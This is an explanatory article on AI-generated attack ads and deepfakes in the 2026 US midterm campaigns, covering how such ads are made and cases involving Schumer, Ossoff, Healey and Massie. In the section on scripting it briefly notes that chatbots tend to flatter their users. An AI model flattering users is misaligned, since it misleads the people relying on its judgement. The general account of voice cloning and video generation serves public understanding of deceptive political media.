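# AI-generated attack ads in the 2026 US midterm campaigns

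## What an AI-generated attack ad is and how campaigns came to use it

During the campaigns for the United States midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates, party committees and independent groups ran ads that used generative artificial intelligence (AI) to show opposing politicians saying things they had never said aloud or doing things they had never done. Generative AI is software that creates pictures, video, speech or text from a written instruction or a set of samples. A few campaigns had tried the technique in the 2024 cycle but spent little on it. In the 2026 midterms, sponsors spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the previous cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). No federal law regulated such ads, though more than 30 states had passed rules of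 some kind by June 2026, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* by the law firm Wiley.

### Terms

An AI-generated ad is a political ad whose makers used generative AI to create or alter some or all of its pictures, video or sound. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks US political advertising, uses a similar definition. Its release *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts ads "generated or enhanced" with AI tools, which covers both fully synthetic ads and filmed ads with a few seconds of AI-generated crowd footage.

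An attack ad is meant mainly to damage an opponent. By June 2026 campaigns were using AI "almost exclusively" for attacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). One exception was an ad for Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat running for Congress in Illinois, in which the former congressman Bobby Rush endorsed him in an AI-enhanced voice because cancer had weakened Rush's vocal cords. Tiffany Hsu, who covers disinformation for The New York Times, gave that example to Glueck in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

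A deepfake is realistic synthetic video, image or audio that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Hsu defines it as "a deceptive image or video of a real person", so a sponsor who has labelled a deepfake can reply that it deceived nobody. The Wesleyan Media Project's definition does not require deception, only that the video depict something the person did not do. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. It can be the soundtrack of a deepfake video or be used without one, over still photographs or in phone calls.

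These ads can carry a "paid for by" notice, which names the sponsor, and a written or spoken AI disclaimer, which tells the audience that the makers used AI. An ad can have one without the other. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, described a 43-second video from Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, that showed "paid for by Blakeman for New York" in small text throughout but did not mention that its images of two Democratic opponents were made with AI.

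### From script to air time

An AI-generated ad, like any other, begins with a script. For a deepfake, the script includes the lines the opponent will appear to speak, which the writer takes from the public record or makes up. Some ad makers now use AI at this stage too. Trent Wisecup, creative director of the Republican ad firm FP1 Strategies, described his routine in *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026). He has trained Google's Gemini model on 125 of his award-winning ads, and he revises a script until Gemini gives it an A. Since chatbots tend to flatter their users, he then has Anthropic's Claude grade the same text. For important projects, he also tests the script on two AI personas, a man and a woman of the sort his candidate needs to win over, with occupations, home towns and AI-made portraits. Wisecup rates these panels alongside the best focus groups he has sat in,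 though this is only his impression.

The next step is to gather source footage and voice samples, which are plentiful for politicians because they give so many speeches, debates and interviews. A voice-cloning program uses recordings to model how the target sounds, then generates speech in that voice from whatever text the user types. VentureBeat documented this process for a protest video about Palestine, which was an activist's project and not a campaign ad. Its maker, Lurt, used ElevenLabs software and samples of Jill Biden's voice from interviews and appearances to produce a new speech in her cadence.

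Ad makers create the video in two main ways. In lip-syncing, software redraws the mouth and lower face in real footage to match a new soundtrack, leaving the room, clothes and gestures authentic. In video generation, a model produces the whole clip from a typed description, often with a photograph of the target as a guide. Generation became much easier in 2025. Google's Veo 3, released that May, made clips with dialogue, soundtrack and effects, so a separate voice recording was no longer always necessary. Mediaite's *Democrat's AI Campaign Ad Mocks GOP Rival for Taking Policy 'Prompts'* described what seems to have been one of the first political uses, in which Esther Kim Varet, a Democratic candidate for the House, had AI actors mock Representative Young Kim for following "prompts" from President Donald Trump. OpenAI released a competing generator, Sora 2, that autumn.

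An editor then joins the clips and adds material such as narration, music, headlines and genuine footage. Lurt, for instance, combined the cloned speech with Biden campaign film and news reports. Errors can remain after editing. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, noticed that in an ad from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, the synthetic version of the Democrat James Talarico starts writing with a pen and finishes with crayons. That change may be part of the joke. Hsu listed unnaturally smooth and centred images, different reflections in the two eyes and strange blinking as subtler signs, but added that clever prompting gets rid of many of them.

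Before release, the sponsor decides whether to include an AI disclaimer and how prominent to make it. In Paxton's ad, the disclaimer is a line of text that appears at the bottom of the screen after 20 seconds. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports wide variation among other ads. In Michigan, the group Front Line Action put the disclaimer on the screen and in the narration, while in Georgia the Senate Leadership Fund ran deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff with no AI disclaimer. Georgia law did not require one.

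AI makes an ad cheaper to produce but not to run, because a station or website charges for the slot however the sponsor made the ad. The most concrete account of the savings concerns "Name That Nancy", a 30-second digital spot from 2025. In it, game-show contestants guess whether a quotation comes from Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican running for governor of South Carolina, or from the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. FP1 made the ad for a super PAC backing one of Mace's rivals and used AI to generate the studio, audience and contestants. Wisecup told Campaigns & Elections, in *'A Parody Tool'*, that the firm finished the job in a day without hiring actors, building a set or spending a week on a shoot, and that the client paid only the production fee.

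Other estimates are less precise. A spokesperson for the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party body that works to elect Republican senators, told NOTUS that AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work". Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants thought AI would appeal most to small campaigns, which need a stream of digital ads and do not have a $200,000 production budget. *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026), an industry opinion piece in Campaigns & Elections, said AI had cut production time from weeks to hours. All of these sources sell AI production, use it or speak for those who do, and none compared the cost of an AI-generated ad with that of a similar filmed one. Wisecup used to write an acceptable script in about five minutes, and his AI routine has added hours to his working week. AI seems to remove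 most of the cost of actors, sets and cameras, but whether it reduces the total hours of work depends on how ad makers use it.

### Sponsors and outlets

An ad's sponsor can be a candidate's own campaign, as with Paxton's and Blakeman's ads, a party committee such as the NRSC, or an outside group that is neither. The best-known type of outside group is the super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Outside groups face looser rules on spending and reporting than campaigns do, as Dale Leal noted, and voters often can't learn much about them from their names. For example, MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump, backed No Going Back PAC, which ran several AI-generated ads in a Kentucky House race.

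Outside groups pay for much of the advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports that 16 of the 25 biggest ad spenders in two weeks of May were not candidates. The project also has a category for coordinated spending, in which a fund works openly with a campaign. One such fund spent more than $5.5 million in those two weeks on behalf of Senator John Cornyn of Texas.

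The ads ran on broadcast and cable television, on streaming television and online. Streaming television, which advertisers call connected TV or CTV, includes apps on smart televisions, set-top boxes and devices that plug into a television, such as an Apple TV or a PlayStation. It lets a campaign buy small, precisely targeted blocks of viewers, which suits ads that are cheap to produce. *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* argues that a campaign that once made two or three main spots for a whole cycle can now generate dozens of variations.

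Online, an ad can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary post. In January 2026 Paxton, then competing with Cornyn for the Republican nomination, shared a partly AI-made video of Cornyn dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that he announced it on social media as a "NEW AD". A politician with a large following can release such a video without buying air time, and press coverage may spread it further.

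### Four uses of AI

What the audience sees in these ads varies a good deal, and so does what is objectionable about it.

Some AI-generated attack ads show events that never happened. Before the May 2026 Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th congressional district, an ad used deepfakes to show Representative Thomas Massie dining, checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen. Other ads show candidates saying things they never said. In a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in the autumn of 2025, three Republican-endorsed men who went on to lose released AI-generated clips of their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, saying outrageous things. Hsu recalled that people argued afterwards over whether the clips were dangerous or just lighthearted fun.

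Other ads use AI to show candidates speaking words they really wrote. In March 2026 the NRSC released a video of Talarico reciting his old social media posts. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* reported, "The posts were real. Talarico reading them was not." The NRSC's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, defended the ad, saying Democrats were "panicking after seeing and hearing James Talarico's own words", in a statement that Reuters obtained and The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* carried. The words were Talarico's, but viewers heard a voice clone, and the ad's makers chose the tone, facial expression and pauses. A written post has none of these, and they can change how a sentence comes across.

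Paxton's Bible ad mixes the two uses, starting from real words but ending closer to a fabricated event. Dale Leal wrote that it quotes things Talarico said in the past, but Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) found that the makers combined separate remarks about God, Christianity and biological sex, and altered some of the wording. They also set the speech in a scene that never took place, in which Talarico defaces a Bible.

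A third use is open satire or cartoon, which the audience is meant to recognize as unreal. Examples include "Name That Nancy" and an ad from Wes Allen, a candidate for lieutenant governor of Alabama, in which a talking raccoon claims to be the pet of Allen's opponent and complains about him. Wisecup defends AI as a "parody tool" if the maker is open about using it and the joke is obvious. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Michigan Public (2026) that such videos continue a centuries-old tradition of political satire but differ in scale, speed and perhaps realism.

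Sponsors have a practical reason to call their ads satire, because many states treat clearly satirical content more leniently than potentially deceptive content. Blakeman's campaign called one of its disputed ads satire. The Massie ad opened with a notice that it was "satirical" and made with AI, then showed footage that the Washington Examiner called realistic-looking. Viewers who look up halfway through may miss such a notice and believe the footage is real, whatever the sponsor says it intended.

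Finally, ad makers use AI-generated images in place of small visual effects and stock footage, the ready-made clips of scenes such as factories and worried families that fill out most political ads. Harry Dunn, a Democratic House candidate in Maryland, ran an ad with a brief shot of AI-generated men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC" (a pro-Israel lobbying group) throwing golden basketballs at a carnival hoop. Such shots don't show a real person doing anything, so this is usually the least troubling use of AI, but it can still mislead. Crockett used AI in one ad to make her crowd look bigger. This use is also the hardest to count. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, said that its researchers catch the obvious deepfakes and "miss less obvious uses of AI", so published tallies probably overstate deepfakes' share of AI-generated ads.

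### Precedents from 2023 and 2024

Most of these uses predate the 2026 cycle. In April 2023, after President Joe Biden announced that he would seek re-election, the Republican National Committee released an AI-generated ad depicting a dystopian future if he won. Yoksoulian discussed this early example with the advertising scholar Michelle Nelson in *How will generative artificial intelligence affect political advertising in 2024?* The ad's images illustrated a prediction, much as a commissioned artist's drawings might have.

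That June, the presidential campaign of Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, went further and posted AI-generated images of Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the public health official whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. The embrace never happened, and other Republicans criticised the campaign for the images, WITF reported. In July, Never Back Down, a super PAC supporting DeSantis, made an ad in which an AI voice resembling Trump's read aloud his post about Iowa's governor. It planned to air the ad in Iowa as part of a seven-figure ad buy. The group said it had used technology "to give voice to Donald Trump's words", Poynter (2023) reported. A Trump adviser, Chris LaCivita, called the ad a desperate attempt to deceive the public. Both sides of that dispute were Republicans, but by 2026 the NRSC was using Never Back Down's argument to defend AI-generated material about a Democrat.

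The best-known precedent was a robocall rather than an ad. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, voters received automated phone calls in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded in February by banning AI-generated voices in robocalls, and it later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025. The FCC also considered rules on political deepfakes in television and radio ads, Hsu noted, but federal regulation of advertising in response to the robocall went no further.

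The wave of deepfakes that many people feared in 2024 did not arrive. PolitiFact found that much of the misleading viral media in that election consisted of "cheap fakes", authentic material deceptively edited without AI. A Social Science Research Council report, drawing on 20 interviews with consultants, vendors and others, described a handful of campaigns that tried generative AI conspicuously and got wide press coverage but lost their races. One of them, in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic robocaller.

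By the autumn of 2025, anyone could make realistic video by typing a description into Veo 3 or Sora 2. Trump's White House was posting its own AI-generated videos and memes, and Hsu suggested that candidates might become less cautious if the president set the tone. The NRSC had released an entirely AI-generated ad against Roy Cooper, the Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina. Consultants told the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, that they expected more pressure to use AI aggressively to stay competitive.

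Democratic operatives were much slower than Republicans to take up AI, partly out of concern for privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), and the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude. The National Democratic Training Committee discouraged candidates from making deepfakes of their opponents, but some did so anyway, including a Democrat in upstate New York who used AI-generated video to mock the Republican congresswoman Elise Stefanik.

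On 3 November 2026 voters were to fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and 36 governorships. Republicans held both chambers of Congress, and Democrats planned to pursue federal limits on AI in campaign ads if they won control. By late October AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, estimated total ad spending for the cycle at more than $10 billion, so AI-generated ads were only a small part of what voters saw.

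## The first ads of the cycle: Chuck Schumer, Jon Ossoff and Maura Healey

On 17 October 2025 the NRSC released a 30-second video in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, appears to gloat over a federal government shutdown. The committee had already used generative AI in a music video and in part of an ad against Janet Mills, the governor of Maine and a Senate candidate. Those earlier AI ads had drawn only a few thousand views each, NOTUS reported, and the Schumer video reached a far larger audience. By late January a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia had released a fake video of Jon Ossoff, and a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts had released one of Maura Healey. The NRSC based its video on something Schumer had said. The Georgia campaign based its ad on a vote but invented Ossoff's words, and the Massachusetts campaign had the fake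 Healey recite its criticisms of her.

### The Schumer video

Government funding had lapsed at the end of September, and Senate Democrats were refusing to pass a stopgap bill unless Republicans negotiated over health care costs (The Washington Times, 2025). On 8 October Schumer discussed the standoff in his Capitol office with reporters from Punchbowl News, a Washington political outlet. He told them it was "still a hard fight" but that his party was doing better each day "as the message sinks in", according to the extract in The Daily Signal. He also said, "Every day gets better for us." He credited preparation, saying Democrats had known that health care would be the focal point when the money ran out, whereas Republicans had expected to "threaten us, bamboozle us" and see the Democrats submit within a day or two. Gizmodo's *A GOP Account Posted a Chuck Schumer Deepfake* took his "every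 day" remark to mean that the Democrats' health care message was getting through, which fits the surrounding sentences.

Punchbowl published the quotation on 9 October without audio or video, and Republicans attacked it immediately. Vice President JD Vance called it "a vile sentiment", according to MEAWW's *JD Vance, GOP leaders blast Chuck Schumer* (2025), and the White House called it "disgusting and revealing", according to Fox News. At a press conference on 10 October, Senate Majority Leader John Thune paraphrased it more carefully, saying Schumer might think the shutdown was improving "the political prospects of the Democrats" but it was getting a lot worse for the American people (Office of Senator John Thune, 2025). The NRSC therefore had an attack line that was already a week old, but no footage to go with it.

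Dean Karayanis, a former producer for the radio host Rush Limbaugh, quoted much of the ad's script in an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2025). After the fake Schumer speaks the line, a narrator says he "thinks playing with Americans' livelihoods is just a game". The clip repeats as he breaks into a wide grin, and the narrator asks, "Really, Chuck? How's that?" The ad then cuts to real footage about the shutdown's costs, including stress on military families and lapsing food aid, and to Republicans blaming the Democrats. At the end the narrator says the shutdown "is making things worse across America and Democrats love it", and Schumer smiles again in close-up. An Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) pointed out that the close-up is also AI-generated.

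The NRSC posted the video on X and YouTube. It had almost 500,000 views on X by that afternoon, NOTUS found, and more than 1.8 million by early November, according to Karayanis. Some of those views probably came from press coverage, since news outlets wrote about the ad within hours.

The AI disclaimer, "AI GENERATED", appeared in small, transparent lettering under the NRSC's logo in the bottom right-hand corner of the fake footage. On YouTube, the video was also labelled "Altered or synthetic content". Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated media, told NPR that the disclaimer wasn't clear or obvious, particularly to people "doom scrolling" through social media. WUFT carried the NPR report as *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). Jon Levine, a political reporter at the right-leaning Washington Free Beacon, noticed the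 disclaimer but still wrote on X, "We are at the doorstep of a terrifying new world."

Journalists disagreed about how realistic the fake Schumer video looked. Gizmodo said it resembled a hastily animated stock photo and doubted that savvy viewers would take it for a news clip. NOTUS called it realistic. NPR contrasted it with earlier AI videos of Schumer that were easy to spot as fakes, such as one that Trump posted on the eve of the shutdown. In that video, Schumer swears about his own party while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wears a cartoonish sombrero.

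Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, answered critics of the video by saying, "These are Chuck Schumer's own words." The committee described the video in its press release as "visualizing" his comment. Rodriguez told the Associated Press that campaigns would use AI-generated content within "legal and ethical parameters", and on X she wrote, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." Schumer's office did not respond to NPR, and the NRSC's Democratic counterpart did not respond to the Associated Press. In the first days, criticism of the video came mostly from academics and journalists, some of them at conservative publications.

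### The Ossoff video

On 10 November 2025, the Senate campaign of Representative Mike Collins released a deepfake video of Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia whose seat Collins was seeking. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025) quotes the fake Ossoff as saying, "I just voted to keep the government shut down." The fake Ossoff says people tell him it will "hurt farmers, but I wouldn't know", because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Of people who receive SNAP, the federal food aid programme, he says, "Don't think they're at my New York or California fundraisers, so who cares?"

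The vote was the only part of this that was real. Eight Senate Democrats broke with their party that day to end the shutdown, and Ossoff was not among them, according to AccessWDUN's *Rep. Collins unveils AI ad criticizing Sen. Ossoff over government shutdown* (2025). In a statement the day before, he had said that health insurance premiums were about to double for 1.4 million Georgians and that Trump refused to fix the problem. In the statement he also criticised Trump for withholding SNAP benefits, so the fake Ossoff says roughly the opposite of what the real one had just said about food aid. Collins's campaign wrote the lines about the farm and the fundraisers itself. It made the moving image of Ossoff from his official Senate portrait, including the Senate pin on his lapel.

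The lines are so crude that the makers may have expected everyone to recognise them as fake. Patricia Murphy, a columnist at The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, heard about the video from a friend who could not believe Ossoff would say such things and seems to have thought it was real. Murphy wrote that the words were exaggerated enough to leave some doubt. Nathan Price, a political scientist at the University of North Georgia, told WSB-TV that "some people are going to believe what they see" even if others realise it is fake.

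A small disclaimer identified the video as AI-generated, but on phones a caption covered it. Viewers could see the disclaimer only if they opened the video full screen and then tapped again to clear the caption, so many would never have seen it.

Collins's campaign did not apologise. It said it would be "at the forefront embracing new tactics and strategies" to get past "lopsided legacy media coverage", and noted that the NRSC and the White House had made AI videos too. The Georgia Democratic Party accused Collins of trying "to deceive voters", but some of the sharpest criticism came from his own side. The campaign of Derek Dooley, a rival for the Republican nomination, mocked him for "shooting himself in the foot". Eric Von Haessler, a conservative radio host, called him a "dirtbag", and another host, Martha Zoller, said none of her listeners had liked the video. Both hosts' remarks come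 from *Eric Von Haessler*, a Democratic Party of Georgia press release that collects hostile comments, so they are not evidence of how Republicans in general felt.

The newspaper then asked the leading Senate campaigns to promise not to mislead voters with deepfakes that made up an opponent's words or actions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025) reported that only Ossoff's campaign clearly agreed. Ossoff had warned a Senate committee in 2023 that anyone could use AI to depict a candidate falsely "with extreme realism". Collins's campaign said it was "very pleased our ad got people talking" and promised to keep using "all methods permissible under the law".

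Georgia law did not restrict the ad. Two Republican state representatives, Todd Jones and Brad Thomas, had twice persuaded the Georgia House to pass a bill that would require clear disclosure of AI content and ban AI videos in the 60 days before an election. The bill died in the state Senate both times. To make their case at a 2024 hearing, they had played a deepfake of a colleague, Colton Moore, endorsing the bill, which he had loudly opposed. Jones and Thomas had both endorsed Collins.

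It is less clear whether Collins kept his promise to continue. His campaign was still defending the video in the same words in a March 2026 Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune. Two months later, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026) reviewed how Georgia's candidates were using AI. It described no second deepfake from Collins, but found that outside groups had frequently targeted Ossoff with AI-generated attacks. The NRSC had also attacked him in a digital ad with two realistic AI-generated sportscasters, timed to a big University of Georgia football game in December.

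Ossoff's pledge covered deepfakes but not other misleading advertising. In June 2026 he ran an ad claiming that Collins had "admitted" that Trump was in the Epstein files, the government's records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Brasch (2026), in *Did Mike Collins ‘admit’ that Trump was in the Epstein files?*, found that the ad omitted critical facts and rated the claim Mostly False.

### The Healey voice clone

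Maura Healey, the Democratic governor of Massachusetts, launched her campaign for a second term on 20 January 2026. The same day Brian Shortsleeve, one of three Republicans competing to run against her, posted a mock radio ad on Instagram in which a clone of her voice announces the campaign and then lists her alleged failures. According to WBUR's *Republican candidate for Mass. governor uses AI-assisted ad in unregulated landscape* (2026), the fake Healey says she caused high electricity rates by "slapping on excessive fees to fund my climate agenda". She also says that more than 5,000 employers have closed and that the state ranks "50th out of 50 in job growth".

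The ad did not tell listeners that the voice was synthetic, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *AI campaign ad tests limits of 'deepfakes' in Massachusetts elections* (2026). Shortsleeve's caption came closest to a warning, introducing the recording as "what one of her radio ads might sound like - if she was honest". A careful reader would gather that Healey had not made the ad, but the caption does not mention AI. It is also separate from the recording, so anyone who heard a copy elsewhere might get no warning. After the ad drew press attention, the campaign confirmed that it had used AI.

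Two reporters who knew that the voice was fake disagreed about how obvious it was. Phillip Bishop of New England Public Media, whose report New Hampshire Public Radio carried, described "an almost imperceptible robotic tinge", while Deehan (2026), in *AI-generated attack ads are already slopping up Mass. races*, called it "pretty obviously artificial". Since even people listening for a fake disagreed this much, the sound of the voice is not a dependable substitute for a disclaimer.

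Shortsleeve's spokesperson, Holly Robichaud, called the ad a parody but said there was "nothing funny or fake about its substance". Steve Kerrigan, who chairs the state Democratic Party, replied that Shortsleeve "has to create alternative realities" to pretend he had a chance. Robichaud conflates checkable claims with opinion. Voters can check the figures on jobs and closures, but it is Shortsleeve's opinion that the fees were excessive and that Healey imposed them to serve her own agenda, and hearing this in Healey's voice makes it more damning.

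Massachusetts had no law on deepfakes in campaigns at the time. The state House soon passed a bill against materially deceptive election media in the 90 days before a vote. Its exemptions include satire and parody, according to Kate Lipper-Garabedian's *State Representative Lipper-Garabedian Joins Massachusetts House to Pass Bills Regulating AI Use*.

### Real words and an invented performance

The sponsors' common defence was that an ad maker may fairly dramatise what an opponent has said or stands for. On this view, a deepfake is just a more vivid form of the selective quotation campaigns have always used. The NRSC later defended its Talarico video the same way, as Daniel Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*.

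Critics replied that a performance conveys more than the words alone. Karayanis wrote that AI lets ad makers add "subtext" through visual details, such as Schumer's grin or, in some other ad, bloodshot eyes and a sweaty upper lip. *AI Fuels a new Wave of Political Lies* (Hurt and Skeet, 2025) made the same distinction, calling the Schumer quotation accurate but the image of him "maniacally grinning" a fabrication.

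If the sponsors' defence works for any of these ads, it should work for the Schumer video, which recreates six words that he said aloud to reporters but that no camera recorded. Punchbowl's reporters found him "as bullish as he's ever been about his shutdown strategy", a judgement that Thune's office circulated in the Senate Republican Leader's *As Democrats’ Government Shutdown Drags On, Leader Schumer and Progressives Celebrate* (2025). It is therefore reasonable to guess that he sounded confident.

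The ad's most misleading step also did not require AI. In the interview, Schumer explained his remark by talking about health care and preparation. When the ad's narrator asks "How's that?", it cuts instead to scenes of hardship, so that "better for us" sounds like pleasure in other people's trouble. An editor could have created the same impression by showing the quote as text. Karayanis recalled a 1995 ad from the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, that cut a remark by Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, so that he seemed to be talking about Medicare rather than the agency that ran it.

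The "own words" defence is much weaker for the delivery, which AI supplied. Being bullish about a strategy is different from being gleeful about a shutdown, and none of the published extracts from the interview mentions a grin. In a fuller statement to NPR, Rodriguez said the video would show the public "how proud he is of his shutdown". But the quotation doesn't express pride in the shutdown, and voters could see pride on Schumer's face only because the NRSC had used software to put it there.

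Ordinary attack ads also add tone. Gizmodo described the traditional method as reading the quotation in a scary voice and showing it in red text. But viewers know the scary voice belongs to the narrator and can treat it as the sponsor's comment on Schumer, whereas a grin on his own face looks like evidence about him. Farid suggested that the NRSC could have laid the quotation over a picture of Schumer, which would have preserved every word. Karayanis thought the AI version had "far greater impact" than a reading would have had. He offered no measurements, but if he is right, the extra impact comes from the delivery that the AI added.

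The disclaimer does little to settle this, even for people who notice it, because "AI GENERATED" does not distinguish the quotation from the footage. Some viewers may wrongly conclude that Schumer never said the words, while others who already know the quotation may assume that he said it with a grin. A notice such as "real quotation, invented footage" would have been more informative. Hurt and Skeet object to disclaimers altogether, writing that "a disclaimer on a lie does not undo the lie". That is too strong for the Schumer video, whose central quotation is real, but it fits the Ossoff video.

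Collins and Shortsleeve were not quoting their opponents, so they had to rely on the looser claim that the invented words represented them fairly. If a narrator says that Ossoff doesn't care about farmers, voters can discount it as an accusation from Collins, but when Ossoff seems to say it himself, it sounds like a confession. Parody is a better defence, since nobody is supposed to believe a parody, but it works only if the audience knows the performance is fake. The exaggeration in the Ossoff video is a joke to viewers who know this but makes the video more outrageous to those who don't, and hiding the disclaimer behind a caption leaves more viewers unaware that the video is fake.

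## The Kentucky primary: Thomas Massie in an invented romance

In early May 2026 a super PAC called MAGA KY ran an ad that used AI-generated pictures to show Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, in an invented romance with two Democratic congresswomen, Ilhan Omar of Minnesota and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. As a defence, MAGA KY included a line of text in the ad calling it satirical. On 19 May Massie lost the Republican primary in Kentucky's 4th congressional district to Ed Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL. A pro-Massie super PAC had also used deepfakes to attack Gallrein.

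### The race and the sponsor

Massie had angered President Trump by supporting the release of the Epstein files, opposing the tax cuts in the "One Big Beautiful Bill" and criticising the war against Iran, according to Salon (2026). Trump personally recruited Gallrein to run against Massie. Michigan Public's *Endorsed by Trump, Ed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie* (2026) reported that Gallrein accused Massie of siding with the "radical left", while Massie said he agreed with Trump more than he disagreed with him.

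Two Trump aides, Chris LaCivita and Tony Fabrizio, founded MAGA KY in June 2025 to unseat Massie, according to Jewish Insider's *New Trump-aligned super PAC begins $1M ad blitz* (2025). In 2023, LaCivita had condemned a rival group's imitation of Trump's voice as an attempt to deceive the public. In its first filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), MAGA KY (2025) reported raising $2 million by the end of June. Its donors included the hedge fund manager Paul Singer, who gave $1 million, and a group linked to the casino magnate Miriam Adelson, which gave $750,000, according to California Insider.

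By 11 May 2026, MAGA KY had spent $5.6 million on ads, according to AdImpact figures in Axios' *Inside the wild fight to oust a top GOP Trump critic* (2026). California Insider, citing the election data firm Decision Desk HQ, put the group's total spending at more than $7 million by the end of the race. Both figures cover all of the group's work against Massie, so neither gives the cost of the romance ad. All sides together spent nearly $33 million on advertising, a record for a House primary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thomas Massie race sets House primary spending record* (2026).

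### The "throuple" ad

The first words on the screen are "Thomas Massie caught in a throuple!" (a romantic relationship among three people). Massie then appears to hold hands with the two women, dine with them and check into a hotel. In some of the more realistic shots, they walk and laugh together. The footage includes fake security-camera video and tabloid-style photographs, and implies that the three go into a room together, according to WKYU's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026).

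The narrator presents the affair as a political one, saying Massie is "cheating with the Squad on the America First movement". The Squad is the nickname of a group of progressive House Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the narrator calling this "worse than adultery" and "a complete and total betrayal of President Trump and Kentucky conservatives".

White letters at the bottom of the picture read, "This satirical ad was created with artificial intelligence," according to WKYU's transcription. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Wildcard Deploys First Lady’s Law to Blow Up GOP Attack Ad* gives the wording as "created using" and calls the notice small print. The Washington Examiner reported that it appeared at the beginning of the ad. None of these outlets mentioned a spoken version or said how long the text stayed up.

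The ad was out by Monday 4 May, 15 days before the primary. Massie answered questions about it that day after a televised debate that Gallrein had skipped. WKYU treated it as a broadcast ad but did not name the stations, and it also spread online. MAGA KY's first ad, in June 2025, had run on Fox News, on broadcast stations in Cincinnati and Louisville, and online, according to Axios' *Pro-Trump group unleashes first TV ad against Massie* (2025).

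### The ads against Gallrein

Massie's supporters had used deepfakes first. About a month earlier, Kentucky 4th PAC released an ad in which an AI-generated Gallrein flees a Trump rally in fear. In another clip, he runs from a battlefield while Trump shoots at unseen enemies. "Trump was in the foxhole," the narrator says, but "Woke Eddie Gallrein tucked his tail and ran." WKYU found no apparent AI disclaimer in the ad. Axios reported that another pro-Massie ad showed an AI-generated elephant with Trump-like hair and a MAGA cap.

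Kentucky 4th PAC (2026) reported a $750,000 television buy against Gallrein to the FEC in April but did not identify the ad. By 10 June, the PAC's independent spending for the year had reached $6,698,000, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). The company Tamarack Aspen, Inc. had supplied all but $27,500 of the roughly $6.7 million the PAC raised.

Voters could not have known this in early May, when WKYU reported that the group's funders were still unknown. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog organisation, complained to the FEC on 1 June that the group had failed to file a report due 12 days before the primary (*CLC Alleges Pop-Up PAC Targeting Kentucky Primary Violated Federal Reporting Rules*, 2026). Eight days later the Center alleged that Tamarack Aspen was a corporate shell that hid the real donor (*CLC Alleges Straw Donor Secretly Funded Pop-up Super PAC Targeting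 Kentucky*, 2026). The group behind the foxhole ad had not told voters that the pictures were synthetic or, before the vote, where its money came from.

### Responses

Massie called the ad about him "disgusting and defamatory", according to WUKY's *Massie blasts AI ad as 'disgusting and defamatory'* (2026). After the debate he said it was "beyond the pale" and "an insult to older voters who don't know that AI exists" and would think he had really gone on a date with the two women. He thought it might backfire, because "it's always the losing campaign that does the crazy crap".

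Gallrein's spokesperson answered the foxhole ad with a statement from Walter Herd, a retired colonel who called it a "Disneyland AI cartoon" that branded a decorated combat veteran "a coward and traitor". Herd wanted Massie to apologise and take the ad down. Each side blamed the other candidate for the deepfakes, although independent groups had paid for them and neither campaign could withdraw them.

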